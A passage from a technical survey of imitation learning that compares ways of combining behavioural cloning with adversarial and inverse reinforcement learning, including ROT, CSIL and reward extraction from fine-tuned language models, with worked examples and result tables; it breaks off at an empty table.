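The matching ignores order, so a learner that ran the demonstration backwards would match it equally well, unless each input contains several consecutive frames, which show the direction of motion. The reward also ignores actions, so only the cloning term uses the expert's actions.

Adversarial rewards shift whenever the discriminator trains, and Haldar and colleagues chose matching to avoid this. Their reward still changes somewhat, because the encoder learns along with the policy. They limit this change by computing rewards with a copy of the encoder that they update only every 20,000 steps.

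### Letting the critic set the weight

ROT first clones the demonstration, then keeps a frozen copy of the clone and trains the policy to maximise

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,\pi(s))\big] - c\,\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\|a-\pi(s)\|^2\big].$$

$Q$ is the critic's estimate of future reward, $c$ is a constant and $\lambda$ is the adaptive weight. At each update, the program takes a batch of states from the learner's past episodes and uses the critic to value the frozen clone's action and the current learner's action in each state. It sets $\lambda$ to the fraction of states in which the clone's action has the higher value. Haldar and colleagues call this *soft Q-filtering*.

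All their experiments use $c = 0.03$. If the clone wins three quarters of the comparisons in a batch, the value term gets a weight of 0.25 and the cloning error a weight of 0.0225. If the clone wins only a tenth of them, the weights are 0.9 and 0.003, so cloning is 27 times weaker relative to the value term than in the first case.

The weight $\lambda$ doesn't depend on the reward scale, because it is computed from the number of wins regardless of their size, but the constant $c$ still depends on it. Haldar and colleagues scale their reward by a factor of 10. Without that scaling, the same balance would need $c = 0.003$. They report that performance is not very sensitive to $c$, and a single value worked across all their tasks, so a rough setting seems to be enough once the reward scale is fixed.

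The rule can fail when the critic is wrong. The learner is trained to choose actions that the critic values highly, so if the critic overrates a bad action, the learner moves towards it, wins more comparisons against the clone, and weakens the cloning term when it would help most. The weight recovers only after new episodes have corrected the critic. Taken literally, the formula also gives $\lambda = 0$ at the first update, when the learner and the clone are identical and neither can win.

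The rule did well when Haldar and colleagues compared it with a tuned fixed weight and with a schedule that lowers $\lambda$ linearly over the first 20,000 steps. Agents trained with the rule learned as fast as those trained with the linear schedule, and faster on some tasks, with much less variation between runs on the Meta-World manipulation tasks. The rule's main advantage over a good annealing schedule is that there is no schedule to tune.

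A second ablation bears on why a cloned policy collapses when adversarial training begins. Fine-tuning the clone on the matching reward without a cloning term was not much better than starting from a random policy, because the clone lost its skill early on. Haldar and colleagues blame the untrained critic. An untrained discriminator can't be the cause, since this method has none, but the policy and critic share an encoder on the image tasks, so shared layers could again be part of the problem. Adding the cloning term to a randomly initialised policy helped, and combining it with the warm-up worked best.

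### Robots with an hour to practise

On 20 simulated tasks, ROT reached 90% of the expert's score an average of 7.8 times faster than the best rival on each task, which was either plain matching or Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), an adversarial method that reuses old data. Two tasks with speed-ups of 35 and 50 account for much of that average, and the median is about 3.7. Some of the speed-ups are underestimates because several rivals never reached 90%. On two Meta-World tasks, neither ROT nor its rival reached the threshold in the allowed time. DAC was faster on Fetch Push, where an arm pushes an object to a target, needing 600,000 steps to ROT's 1.1 million.

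The real-robot test used one arm, 14 tasks such as hanging a mug and closing a door, and one human demonstration per task. Goals stayed fixed while starting positions varied. After an hour of practice (about 6,000 steps), ROT succeeded in 90.1% of trials, compared with 36.1% for the clone. ROT did much worse on two tasks, inserting a peg into a small box and pressing a switch, probably because the camera couldn't show whether the robot had succeeded.

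Haldar and colleagues also tested a true supervised–adversarial hybrid on the robot, using DAC with the same warm-up and weighting rule. After an hour of adversarial training, it succeeded in only 14.6% of trials, which was worse than the cloned policy it started from. They attribute this to slow learning early in training. In simulation, the same additions improved DAC.

The hybrid's poor result may be partly due to reward scale. The hybrid kept $c = 0.03$, but the settings list a reward scale factor only for the matching reward, and a discriminator's output has its own scale. The cloning term may therefore have been much weaker or much stronger than in ROT. Trying a few values of $c$ with the adversarial reward would have shown whether the reward or the weight caused the poor result. The robot test also did not try the matching reward alone, so the evidence that ROT needs its cloning term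 comes from simulation.

Research on matching rewards continues in *Flow-Matched Motion Priors* (2026) and *FOCUS* (2026). *FOCUS* concerns imitation from observations, where the demonstrations contain no expert actions to clone.

### Weighting each example

A cloning term can still be useful in that setting if other data contain actions. In *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings*, Qu, Li and Zhang (2026) give the learner one expert episode without actions and a large dataset of good and bad behaviour with actions, but no chance to practise. Their reward again needs no discriminator. They train a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data, on 32-step segments of the large dataset, then use its encoder to turn each segment into a vector. A segment's reward is higher when its vector is closer to those of its ten nearest expert segments.

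The policy learns from this reward with ReBRAC, an offline RL algorithm that penalises the policy for departing from the actions in the dataset. This penalty is a cloning term applied to the mixed dataset, so Qu and colleagues multiply it on each recorded step by that step's normalised reward. The policy then stays close to expert-like behaviour and has more freedom elsewhere. This gives each step its own cloning weight, unlike ROT, which changes a single weight over time.

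The comparison of weighted and unweighted penalties covers eight settings. A score of 0 is roughly that of a random policy, and 100 that of an expert. "Medium" data come from a half-competent policy, and "few expert" means that 30 unlabelled expert runs are mixed in.

| Task and data | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, medium | 80.95 ± 1.36 | 84.56 ± 0.68 |
| Hopper, medium | 63.14 ± 2.46 | 67.90 ± 1.59 |
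| HalfCheetah, medium | 44.78 ± 0.08 | 48.00 ± 0.30 |
| HalfCheetah, random + few expert | 67.00 ± 8.78 | 89.70 ± 1.63 |
| Walker2d, medium + few expert | 109.08 ± 0.59 | 108.02 ± 0.76 |
| Hopper, random + few expert | 91.09 ± 9.24 | 88.86 ± 12.28 |
| Door, human + expert | 57.89 ± 5.55 | 101.43 ± 3.73 |
| Hammer, human + expert | 93.33 ± 7.65 | 109.63 ± 9.16 |

Weighting helped in six of the eight settings, and the gain was very large on Door, where a robot hand opens a door. It didn't help in the Walker2d setting, where the unweighted policy had already passed the expert's score of 106.93 and there was nothing left to gain. The result on Hopper with random data is harder to explain. The average fell slightly and the runs varied more, even though weighting should matter most when most of the dataset is useless to copy, and the same mixture produced a gain of 23 points on HalfCheetah. Qu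 and colleagues describe the eight settings as representative, but they tested the full method on many more, so the typical gain is uncertain.

Another comparison suggests how much the weighting contributes. With a uniform reward, which says nothing about the expert, ReBRAC scored 76.40 on the medium Walker2d data. The learned reward raised this to 80.95 and the weighting to 84.56. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, the weighting added more than the reward did. (This assumes that the uniform-reward runs used the ordinary unweighted penalty.)

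Some of the benefit may come from a weaker cloning penalty overall. If the normalised rewards lie between 0 and 1, multiplying the penalty by them lowers its average strength as well as redistributing it. Comparing against a constant penalty with the same average would separate the two effects. The overall coefficient matters, since Qu and colleagues set it by hand to 0.1, 0.4 or 1.0 depending on the family of tasks.

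The weights also depend on the quality of the reward. On Door with data from a cloned policy, the method scored 11.20, while the best competing method scored 100.90. Qu and colleagues suspect that their vectors reflect the stage of a task more than its success. A failed attempt to grip the handle would then resemble expert behaviour, and the weighting would train the policy to copy it.

### Mixing the data instead of the losses

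A learner can also use the expert's actions without a cloning loss. Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the expert's recorded steps into the data from which the RL algorithm learns. Their method HyPE works as follows:

1. Run the learner and store its steps, together with an equal number of runs from the demonstrations.
2. Score all of these steps with the current discriminator.
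3. Train the critic on the mixture, then update the policy using the critic.

The critic learns from the expert's steps which actions lead to good states, even if the learner has never reached those states. This raises the value of the states along the way, and the policy shifts toward them. The proportion of expert data is still a choice, but it doesn't depend on the reward scale because it only sets how many samples in a batch come from the expert.

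Ren and colleagues wanted to reduce unnecessary exploration. In a task with 20 left-or-right choices and a reward at only one of about a million possible endings, an ordinary adversarial learner may have to search most of the endings, and the discriminator may then move the reward. But imitation only requires the learner to do as well as the expert under each reward, and the demonstrations already contain the expert's path.

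They turn this into a bound. After $T$ rounds with $H$ steps per run, a policy $\bar\pi$ picked at random from the rounds satisfies

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\bar\pi) \le \frac{\text{Reg}_\pi(T)}{T} + \frac{H\,\text{Reg}_f(T)}{T}.$$

$\text{Reg}_\pi$ adds up how far the learner fell short of the *expert* under each round's reward. The usual analysis instead compares the learner with the best possible policy for each reward, which is much harder to match. $\text{Reg}_f$ measures how much better the best single reward would have separated the learner from the expert than the discriminator's successive rewards did, and its term in the bound vanishes as training continues. The bound assumes that the discriminator can represent the true reward.

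A second method, HyPER, also learns a model of the environment from both kinds of data. The policy trains inside this model, where runs can start from the expert's states, and uses the real environment only to gather data.

Ren and colleagues tested HyPE and HyPER on four MuJoCo robots with 64 demonstrations. Cloning alone can match the expert with that much data, so they made the tasks harder by sometimes replacing the learner's action with a random one. HyPE and HyPER needed less practice to reach the expert's level than cloning or a well-tuned adversarial method, and their lead was larger on harder tasks. With only five demonstrations, HyPE still learned faster than the other adversarial methods without an environment model, but HyPER did badly, probably because it couldn't learn an accurate model from so little data.

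They also beat a summed-loss hybrid, which adds a squared-error cloning term to the same adversarial method. This is a rare direct comparison between mixing data and mixing losses, but it wasn't quite fair to the hybrid. Ren and colleagues tried six fixed weights from 0.5 to 10 and chose the smallest for Humanoid and Walker, so the best weight for those tasks may have been lower. They also didn't try annealing the weight.

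In a large simulated maze with a four-legged robot, the adversarial baselines scored zero. HyPE made some progress but did worse than cloning, while HyPER did better than cloning. The policy optimiser, TD3+BC, has its own cloning term, and the methods began with 10,000 steps of cloning, so this experiment doesn't show that data mixing makes a cloning weight unnecessary. But the baselines used the same optimiser, so the expert data must account for much of the difference.

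Orsini and colleagues found much less benefit from mixing in expert data. Where it helped, the best mixture usually had 16 to 64 times as much learner data as expert data, and on Humanoid even one expert step for every 256 learner steps did significant harm. They suspect that the discriminator memorises the demonstrations and gives them rewards that are too high, which the critic then learns. The amount of data may explain the disagreement, because a discriminator can memorise a small dataset far more easily. Orsini and colleagues kept every twentieth step of 11 demonstrations, about 550 steps if each run lasts 1,000, while Ren and colleagues had 64,000.

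### How far tuning closes the gap

Orsini and colleagues varied more than 50 design choices but never included a cloning loss during adversarial training, so they can't say whether a hybrid would beat their best agent. They do show how good an adversarial method can be without one. On HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, their tuned agents did excellently even without a regulariser on the discriminator. These are four of the five robots on which Jena and colleagues tested their annealed hybrid. Tuning might therefore have removed most of the hybrid's lead in final score there, including the lead on Ant, though not necessarily its lead in speed. (The best settings did include a cloning warm-up, but its effect was small.)

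Ren and colleagues compared a popular implementation of GAIL on Humanoid with their own adversarial baseline, which has a different discriminator loss, a gradient penalty, a newer optimiser and an RL algorithm that reuses old data. Neither method used a cloning term, yet GAIL was far behind after a million steps. When a hybrid beats stock GAIL by a wide margin, better engineering may therefore explain the whole gap. But HyPE also beat the tuned baseline, which failed completely on the maze. Tuning helps less when the learner has trouble finding any reward.

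Tuning an adversarial method is laborious because the settings interact. Without a regulariser, Orsini and colleagues' discriminators worked best with a learning rate 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's, while most regularised discriminators tolerated a wide range. Scaling the inputs to a common range could help or hurt depending on the task, and often mattered more than the choice of reward function or RL algorithm. Adding AIRL's $\log\pi$ term to the discriminator significantly reduced performance, mainly because it worked badly with one of the RL algorithms that reuse old data. This may be another reason AIRL is a weak baseline.

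The best settings also depend on the source of the demonstrations. Orsini and colleagues found that agents learning from human demonstrations on two robot-hand tasks needed smaller, more strongly regularised discriminators, and did better when the discriminator ignored the expert's actions. People pause to think, for example, and a learner gains nothing by copying the pause. A cloning term trains the learner to copy the expert's actions, including such pauses, so a weight tuned on an RL agent's demonstrations may be too high for human ones. Qu and colleagues used a larger coefficient for human data (1.0) than for data from cloned policies (0.1), but their human datasets were about a hundred times smaller, which may call for a stronger penalty.

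A fair test would give the hybrid and the adversarial baseline the same number of tuning attempts. Orsini and colleagues' main measure corresponds to trying about 13 random settings and keeping the best. However, they picked the best by its score on the true task, which someone with only demonstrations can't do. The same problem applies to choosing a fixed cloning weight. Soft Q-filtering and expert-likeness weighting adjust the weight without using the true score, but each still has a constant to set by hand.

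## Learning a reward by supervised losses without a discriminator

Hybrid-AIRL's poker tests did not include a reward made from a cloned policy's log-probabilities, but other researchers have tested such rewards on robots and language models. These rewards need neither a discriminator nor a weight to balance a cloning loss against an adversarial one.

### From a policy to its reward

The idea rests on a particular model of the expert. Assume that the expert maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from a prior policy $p$, which is usually uniform. The strength of the penalty is the *temperature* $\alpha$. In entropy-regularised RL, the best policy for such an agent is

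$$\pi(a\mid s) = p(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big((Q(s,a)-V(s))/\alpha\big),$$

where $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$ is the value of taking action $a$, and $V(s)$ is the value of the state, which also makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and substituting for $Q$ gives

$$\alpha\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{p(a\mid s)} = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] - V(s).$$

The right-hand side is the true reward plus a shaping term with potential $V$. A policy's log-probabilities are therefore a reward with the same optimal policy as the true reward.

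The log-ratios don't reveal $V$, so like AIRL's ideal $f$ they mix immediate and later rewards. Suppose an agent chooses between two doors. The only reward is 1.39, given in the room behind door A. With $\alpha = \gamma = 1$, the agent chooses A 80% of the time. The log-ratio is 0.47 for A, −0.92 for B, and zero inside the rooms, where the agent has nothing to choose. The recovered reward is therefore given at the door, one step too early. This does no harm until somebody swaps the rooms, when the recovered reward is still higher for A even though the true reward is now behind B.

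Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, aim for a reward that improves a behaviour-cloned policy in the environment where the expert acted. They do not try to recover the true reward because, they note, that would take demonstrations from two environments or with two discount factors, which are rarely available.

### Improving a clone on its own reward

Their method, coherent soft imitation learning (CSIL), works as follows:

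1. Clone the demonstrations with a policy that returns to uniform random actions where there is no data.
2. Freeze a copy of the clone and use $\alpha(\log\pi_{\text{clone}} - \log p)$ as the reward, with $p$ uniform.
3. Train a critic on the demonstrations with this reward.
4. Improve the policy by RL in the environment, at a lower temperature $\beta$.

"Coherent" means that the clone is already optimal for the reward derived from it. This protects the clone at the start of RL, but RL at the original temperature then cannot improve it, even in states where the clone acts at random.

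The lower temperature gives the learner a reason to return to states that the demonstrations cover, which cloning alone never teaches. If the clone chooses A 80% of the time and B 20% in a familiar state, then at $\alpha = 1$ its average reward is 0.19 and the penalty for departing from uniform is also 0.19, so the state has a value of zero. An unfamiliar state, where the clone acts uniformly, also has a value of zero. Lowering the temperature to $\beta = 0.5$ raises the familiar state's value to 0.15 and leaves the unfamiliar state's at zero. The learner also becomes more decisive than the expert, choosing A 94% of the time in the familiar state.

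This requires the cloned policy to be uncertain in unfamiliar states, but ordinary networks are not. Watson and colleagues found that the actions these networks predict outside the data typically drift to the limits of the action range, which makes the log-probabilities there arbitrary. They added a wide final layer with a periodic activation function, which makes the policy return approximately to the prior in those states.

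Two practical changes bring the method closer to a hybrid. Policies diverged during RL when they were penalised for departing from a uniform policy, so Watson and colleagues penalised departures from the clone instead. This is the frozen-reference form of policy supervision. They also found that refining the reward during RL can help, by raising it on the expert's data and lowering it on the learner's. This is an adversarial update, although the clone's own network is used in place of a discriminator.

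### CSIL against cloning and adversarial imitation

Watson and colleagues used small environments with known dynamics, so they could compute each method's policy without the errors of deep RL. They trained on a calm version of each environment and tested on both that version and a "windy" one that pushes the agent off course. The "dense" environment has several goals and lets the agent start anywhere, while the "sparse" environment has one start, one goal and one forbidden state.

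| Return | Cloning | GAIL | Inverse Q-learning | CSIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, calm | 0.200 | 0.253 | 0.244 | 0.257 | 0.266 |
| Dense, windy | 0.086 | 0.105 | 0.104 | 0.107 | 0.123 |
| Sparse, calm | 1.237 | 1.237 | 1.237 | 1.237 | 1.237 |
| Sparse, windy | 0.002 | 0.043 | 0.002 | 0.044 | 0.052 |

Cloning is perfect on the calm sparse task but almost useless with wind. CSIL and GAIL both recover most of the lost performance, and their results are so close that the benefit over cloning seems to come from planning with a reward, however the reward was learned.

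The larger tests used ten seeds per task. On the standard MuJoCo robots, CSIL closely matched the best of five rivals, including the adversarial method DAC. On the Adroit tasks, which involve a robot hand with a 27-dimensional action space, the adversarial and other min–max methods did poorly, while CSIL matched or beat behavioural cloning. CSIL also learned with less practice than an RL agent that had the demonstrations and the true reward.

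Watson and colleagues also warmed up inverse Q-learning and one other method with behavioural cloning. Both quickly lost the cloned behaviour because their rewards started from random values. This agrees with Xu and colleagues' explanation of failed warm-ups, and CSIL uses nearly the same remedy.

CSIL's advantage shrank when the learner could not interact with the environment and had only a fixed set of extra recordings. No method solved the tasks from a few demonstrations, though two methods designed for this setting did comparatively well. The online comparison did not include a hybrid that sums supervised and adversarial losses. Watson and colleagues argue that such hybrids need careful weighting, but CSIL has its own settings, including two temperatures and a special network.

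In robot manipulation tasks learned from human demonstrations, episodes end on success and the coherent reward is usually positive, so the learner gained more reward by delaying success. This survival bonus arose even without a discriminator. Watson and colleagues computed an upper bound on the reward and subtracted it, so that every step was penalised. With up to 200 demonstrations, CSIL then performed well on all the tasks when given the positions of the robot and objects, while DAC struggled on the harder ones.

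### Fine-tuning a large robot model

In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to pi-0.5, a robot-control model with billions of parameters. Running RL on the whole model would take too much compute, so they froze it, cloned the demonstrations with a much smaller policy, and had the robot carry out the average of the two models' actions. They then trained only the small policy with RL, using CSIL++, an updated version of CSIL. The reward came from the cloned version of that policy.

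The experiments covered six simulated tasks with five seeds each. CSIL++ achieved at least 90% success on five of them, and on Threading, a precise insertion task, it raised success from 14% to 92%. It was the only method whose performance never fell below the original model's on any task. ResFit, which learns a correction to the large model from a success signal, was the strongest competing method. It did better than CSIL++ on Mug Cleanup and matched it on three other tasks, but its performance dropped early in training on four of the six.

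A closer comparison used plain RL with the same small network, cloning stage and stored demonstrations, but with a reward of −1 per step until success. Scherer and colleagues measured the area between each learning curve and perfect performance, on a scale from 0 (always successful) to 5 (never successful). On Threading, CSIL++ scored 1.04 and plain RL scored 4.83. On Hammer Cleanup, which the original model had almost solved, CSIL++ scored 0.03 and plain RL scored 3.54.

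These gaps are large, but the two methods differ in more than the reward. CSIL++ also penalises departures from the clone, which could prevent the early drop by itself. Scherer and colleagues say that a rival method, DICE-RL, avoids the drop with a cloning-based penalty and an ordinary RL reward, though it appears to need about three times as much practice as CSIL++ on some tasks. This suggests the penalty preserves the clone's skill and the learned reward adds speed. Adding the penalty to plain RL would have tested this directly.

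They also asked whether the practice time would be better used to collect demonstrations. On a real arm that had to push a cube along a track, CSIL++ performed almost perfectly after 50,000 steps, or about 28 minutes of practice. The large model, trained instead on 50,000 additional expert samples, succeeded about half the time.

The kind of action the clone predicts also matters. In one version, the small policy learned a correction to the large model's action instead of a complete action. Its log-probabilities then separated expert steps from the learner's less clearly, and training became unstable on two tasks. Scherer and colleagues think this clone mostly modelled the large model's errors, which contain little information about how the expert behaves.

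### Supervised fine-tuning as inverse Q-learning

Because SFT is a form of cloning, an SFT model should contain a reward too. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) makes the connection through *inverse Q-learning*, which learns a single function $Q$. The policy is the softmax of $Q$, and the reward that makes $Q$ consistent is $r = Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$. For a language model, $Q$ can be the logits, the raw scores the network assigns to each possible next token.

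With $\gamma = 1$ and no penalty on the size of the reward, inverse Q-learning maximises the total implied reward of the expert's text minus the value of the prompt. The values cancel along the text:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big[Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_{t+1})\big] - V(s_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big[Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)\big] = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t),$$

because the value after the last token is zero. The right-hand side is the log-likelihood that SFT maximises.

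Li and colleagues conclude that SFT already learns a reward for every token. The equation equally implies that, without a penalty on the reward, inverse Q-learning learns nothing from the demonstrations that SFT does not. SFT leaves $V$ free, since adding a constant to all the logits in a state doesn't change the probabilities, so the reward is again known only up to shaping.

They also prove that the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the policy. The theorem assumes a penalty that grows at least quadratically with the reward, but the match with SFT holds only without one. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the quality of a reward taken from an ordinary SFT model.

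Using the log-probabilities directly as rewards causes a practical problem. They are never positive, so every extra token costs something and the model learns to stop early. Li and colleagues subtract the log-probabilities of a checkpoint saved halfway through SFT:

$$\hat r(s,a) = \log\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a\mid s) - \log\pi_{\text{half}}(a\mid s).$$

In one example, a correct calculation of overtime pay was altered to multiply by 2.2 instead of 1.2. The wrong digit received a low reward, while the rewards for most of the surrounding tokens stayed the same.

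For the main test, they fine-tuned four base models on 100,000 prompts and responses, then ran RL on the same prompts with the new reward. They used GPT-4o to compare the results with the SFT model's responses. The table gives win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, where 50% is a tie with SFT. SPIN, in the first column, trains a model to prefer the demonstrations to its own responses, so it is the baseline closest to an adversarial method.

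| Win rate against SFT (%) | SPIN | Reward at the end only | Reward per token | Per token, no checkpoint subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 53.3 | 60.3 | 62.5 | 46.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 51.4 | 54.6 | 55.2 | 44.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.0 | 49.8 | 60.7 | 40.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 54.7 | 58.0 | 58.9 | 48.1 |

The method beat SFT for every model on this and two other prompt sets, with win rates between 55% and 67%. Giving the reward token by token usually helped only slightly, except on Mistral.

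The last column matters more for the theory because it shows that training with the SFT model's log-probabilities as the only reward made the models worse than SFT on Arena-Hard, even though the derivation presents them as a valid reward. The gain depends on subtracting the log-probabilities of a checkpoint. One from about the middle of training worked best, since an earlier one was too weak a reference and a later one was too similar to the final model.

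### Rewarding what fine-tuning changed

In *Self-Rewarding PPO*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) subtract the original base model's log-probability instead of a checkpoint's. Their reward for a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is $\log\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)$. They credit CSIL as the inspiration, and the base model replaces CSIL's uniform prior.

It may seem odd that a model can improve on a reward computed from its own probabilities. If RL penalises departures from the SFT model with strength $\beta$, the best policy is

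$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the subtracted model. RL continues in the direction in which SFT was already moving. Suppose SFT doubled the odds of one response over another. With $\beta = 0.5$, the new optimum multiplies those odds by another four, and with $\beta = 0.2$ by another 32. Zhang and colleagues used penalties of these two sizes, although their short runs with tiny learning rates probably stopped well before the optimum.

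Continuing in the same direction helps if SFT was improving the model's answers and could have improved them further. It also amplifies any bad habits the model picked up during SFT. The advantage over more SFT is that the model trains on its own responses and can use prompts for which nobody has written an answer.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B on a mixture of 326,000 instruction examples, then ran RL on prompts from a different dataset. Mistral's average over four benchmarks rose from 29.96 to 32.43. Running SFT for six passes through the data instead of two lowered the average to 24.22, and SPIN lowered it to 28.29. LLaMA's accuracy at following precise instructions rose from 28.4% to 41.5%, compared with 31.1% for RL on a reward model trained from preferences. But its score on graduate-level science questions with step-by-step reasoning fell from 25.67 to 18.30.

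More than half of Mistral's average gain came from AlpacaEval, on which a language model judges the responses. Such judges often favour longer answers, so the benchmark also reports a win rate that controls for length:

| AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Length-controlled, SFT | Length-controlled, after RL | Ordinary, SFT | Ordinary, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 8.95 | 12.47 | 4.60 | 13.23 |
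| LLaMA | 9.48 | 11.86 | 4.97 | 7.95 |
| Mistral, extra SFT data | 22.63 | 21.73 | 16.21 | 21.18 |
| LLaMA, extra SFT data | 19.72 | 19.20 | 14.29 | 23.48 |

The extra data were 9,000 GPT-4 responses to prompts from the RL dataset. With them, RL raised the ordinary win rate considerably but slightly lowered the length-controlled one, so the apparent improvement in conversation came largely from longer answers. Longer answers may also explain part of Li and colleagues' win rates. The extra-data runs also produced gains that length can't easily explain, such as the rise in Mistral's accuracy on school maths problems from 35.2% to 41.4%.

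Zhang and colleagues also tried giving the reward token by token, but the responses kept getting longer. Almost every token had a non-negative reward, so stopping meant giving up further rewards. They solved this by giving the whole sum at the end of the response. Li and colleagues had more success with token-level rewards, possibly because their halfway checkpoint had already learned the style of the demonstrations, so a token got little reward merely for matching that style.

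### One coefficient between likelihood and inverse Q-learning

The equivalence with SFT disappears once inverse Q-learning penalises large rewards. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this to connect the two methods with a single coefficient $\lambda$. They minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[-\log\pi(a\mid s) + \lambda\big(v(s) + \log\pi(a\mid s) - \gamma\,v(s')\big)^2\Big],$$

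where $v$ is a rescaled value computed from the logits. At $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary SFT. The expression inside the square is the implied reward, so a larger $\lambda$ keeps rewards closer to zero. It also gives meaning to the constant that SFT leaves free, because $v(s)$ now has to agree with the value of the text one token later.

Both terms of this hybrid-like loss use only the expert's text, so training needs no discriminator or generated samples. For the largest T5 model in the study, with about 3 billion parameters, one inverse Q-learning update took 1.4 seconds, compared with 1.0 for SFT. A GAIL update took about as long as an inverse Q-learning update, plus 1.8 seconds to generate text.

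Wulfmeier and colleagues varied $\lambda$ on English-to-German translation with a small PaLM 2 model. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference:

| $\lambda$ | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development set | 26.92 | 29.14 | 28.93 | 29.07 | 29.20 | 28.89 | 28.89 | 28.92 |
| Test set | 32.34 | 34.84 | 34.51 | 34.79 | 34.63 | 35.68 | 34.35 | 33.69 |

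Setting $\lambda = 0.05$ already gives nearly all the benefit. The peak at 0.7 is probably chance, since it does not appear on the development set, which would have led a researcher to choose 0.5. This coefficient is much easier to set than a typical mixing weight, at least for translation. SFT was overfitting on this task, so part of the gain may come from regularisation.

On summaries and maths problems, inverse Q-learning generally matched or slightly beat SFT and produced more varied text. The penalty may explain the variety, because it pulls rewards towards zero. Under entropy-regularised RL, the best policy for a reward of zero keeps the most continuations open, which favours variety across the whole text. SFT with a bonus for randomness at each token gave a worse trade-off between quality and variety.

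GAIL was harder to train. The T5 models needed to start from an SFT checkpoint, and Wulfmeier and colleagues had great difficulty stabilising GAIL on PaLM 2. When summarising news articles, T5 models trained with GAIL often wrote until they reached the length limit. Adding a likelihood loss with a weight of 1 improved the summaries considerably, although GAIL did not need it on maths problems. So adding a likelihood loss to the adversarial loss can help when training language models, but inverse Q-learning avoids the instability that makes this addition necessary.

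They then tested the implied rewards by adding them up for each generated text and correlating the total with a standard quality score. For this test they used a version of inverse Q-learning that also trains on some of the model's own text.

| Rank correlation with quality | Inverse Q-learning | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries (ROUGE-1) | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| Maths (correct answer) | 0.17 | −0.02 |

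The SFT column may test the wrong quantity, so it is weaker evidence than it appears against the claim that SFT already contains a useful reward. Without discounting, the implied rewards of a text add up to its log-probability plus the value of the prompt, which SFT does not determine. That arbitrary value differs between prompts and could hide a real relationship. Li and colleagues drop the value term for this reason, and keeping it lowered their win rates by 2 to 9 points. The correlations therefore show that the penalty and the model's own text produce a meaningful reward, but they don't show that SFT's log-probabilities are useless.

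### Training the reward with the cloning loss

All these methods take the reward from a policy that has already copied the expert. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the cloning loss to train the reward, and trains the policy only with RL. On this view, a reward is good if training a policy on it makes the policy act more like the expert.

The method has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the learner acts in the environment and updates its parameters $\theta$ on the current reward $R_\psi$. With the simplest RL update, this gives

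$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[G_\psi\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big],$$

where $G_\psi$ is the learned reward collected after the action and $\eta$ is the learning rate. In the outer loop, the program measures the cloning loss of the *updated* policy on the demonstrations and changes the reward parameters $\psi$ to reduce it:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{BC}}}{\partial\psi} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{BC}}(\theta')}{\partial\theta'}\cdot\frac{\partial\theta'}{\partial\psi}.$$

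The second factor is how much a small change in the reward would have changed the policy update. In the one-state example, suppose the learner chooses A 50% of the time and the expert chooses it 80% of the time. With $\eta = 1$, increasing the reward for A by 0.1 would raise the learner's probability of choosing A to 50.6% and lower the cloning loss from 0.693 to 0.686, so the outer loop increases that reward.

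In this example, without a bonus for randomness, both loops can converge only when the learner chooses A 80% of the time and the two rewards are equal. A new policy can't learn anything from equal rewards once they are frozen. The method suits experts who nearly always make the same choice, as in the reaching tasks that Szot and colleagues used.

Because its inner loop uses the learner's own experience, BC-IRL also trains the reward in states outside the demonstrations. Szot and colleagues argue that the usual maximum-entropy objective, which AIRL shares, tends to put high rewards along the expert's paths and low ones everywhere else. They illustrate this with a task in which a point moves to the centre of a plane. From four demonstrations starting in the corners, AIRL learned an X-shaped reward, while BC-IRL learned one that rises smoothly towards the goal from every side.

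The BC-IRL experiments froze each learned reward and used it to train new policies from starting positions that the demonstrations did not cover. The average squared distance to the goal was 0.04 with BC-IRL's reward, 0.53 with AIRL's, 1.04 with f-IRL's and 0.36 with exact maximum-entropy IRL's. There were only three seeds, and some of the error margins were larger than the averages. With three times as much training, policies using AIRL's reward reached 0.08, so that reward was mainly slow to learn from rather than wrong. When an obstacle blocked the way to the goal, BC-IRL's advantage over exact maximum-entropy IRL disappeared (0.79 ± 0.65 against 0.83 ± 0.01), and a simple hand-written reward for getting closer to the goal worked better than BC-IRL's.

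The results were stronger on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point in space. The 100 demonstrations had goals inside a cube with 20 cm sides, and the tests used larger cubes:

| Success rate | 25 cm | 40 cm | 55 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
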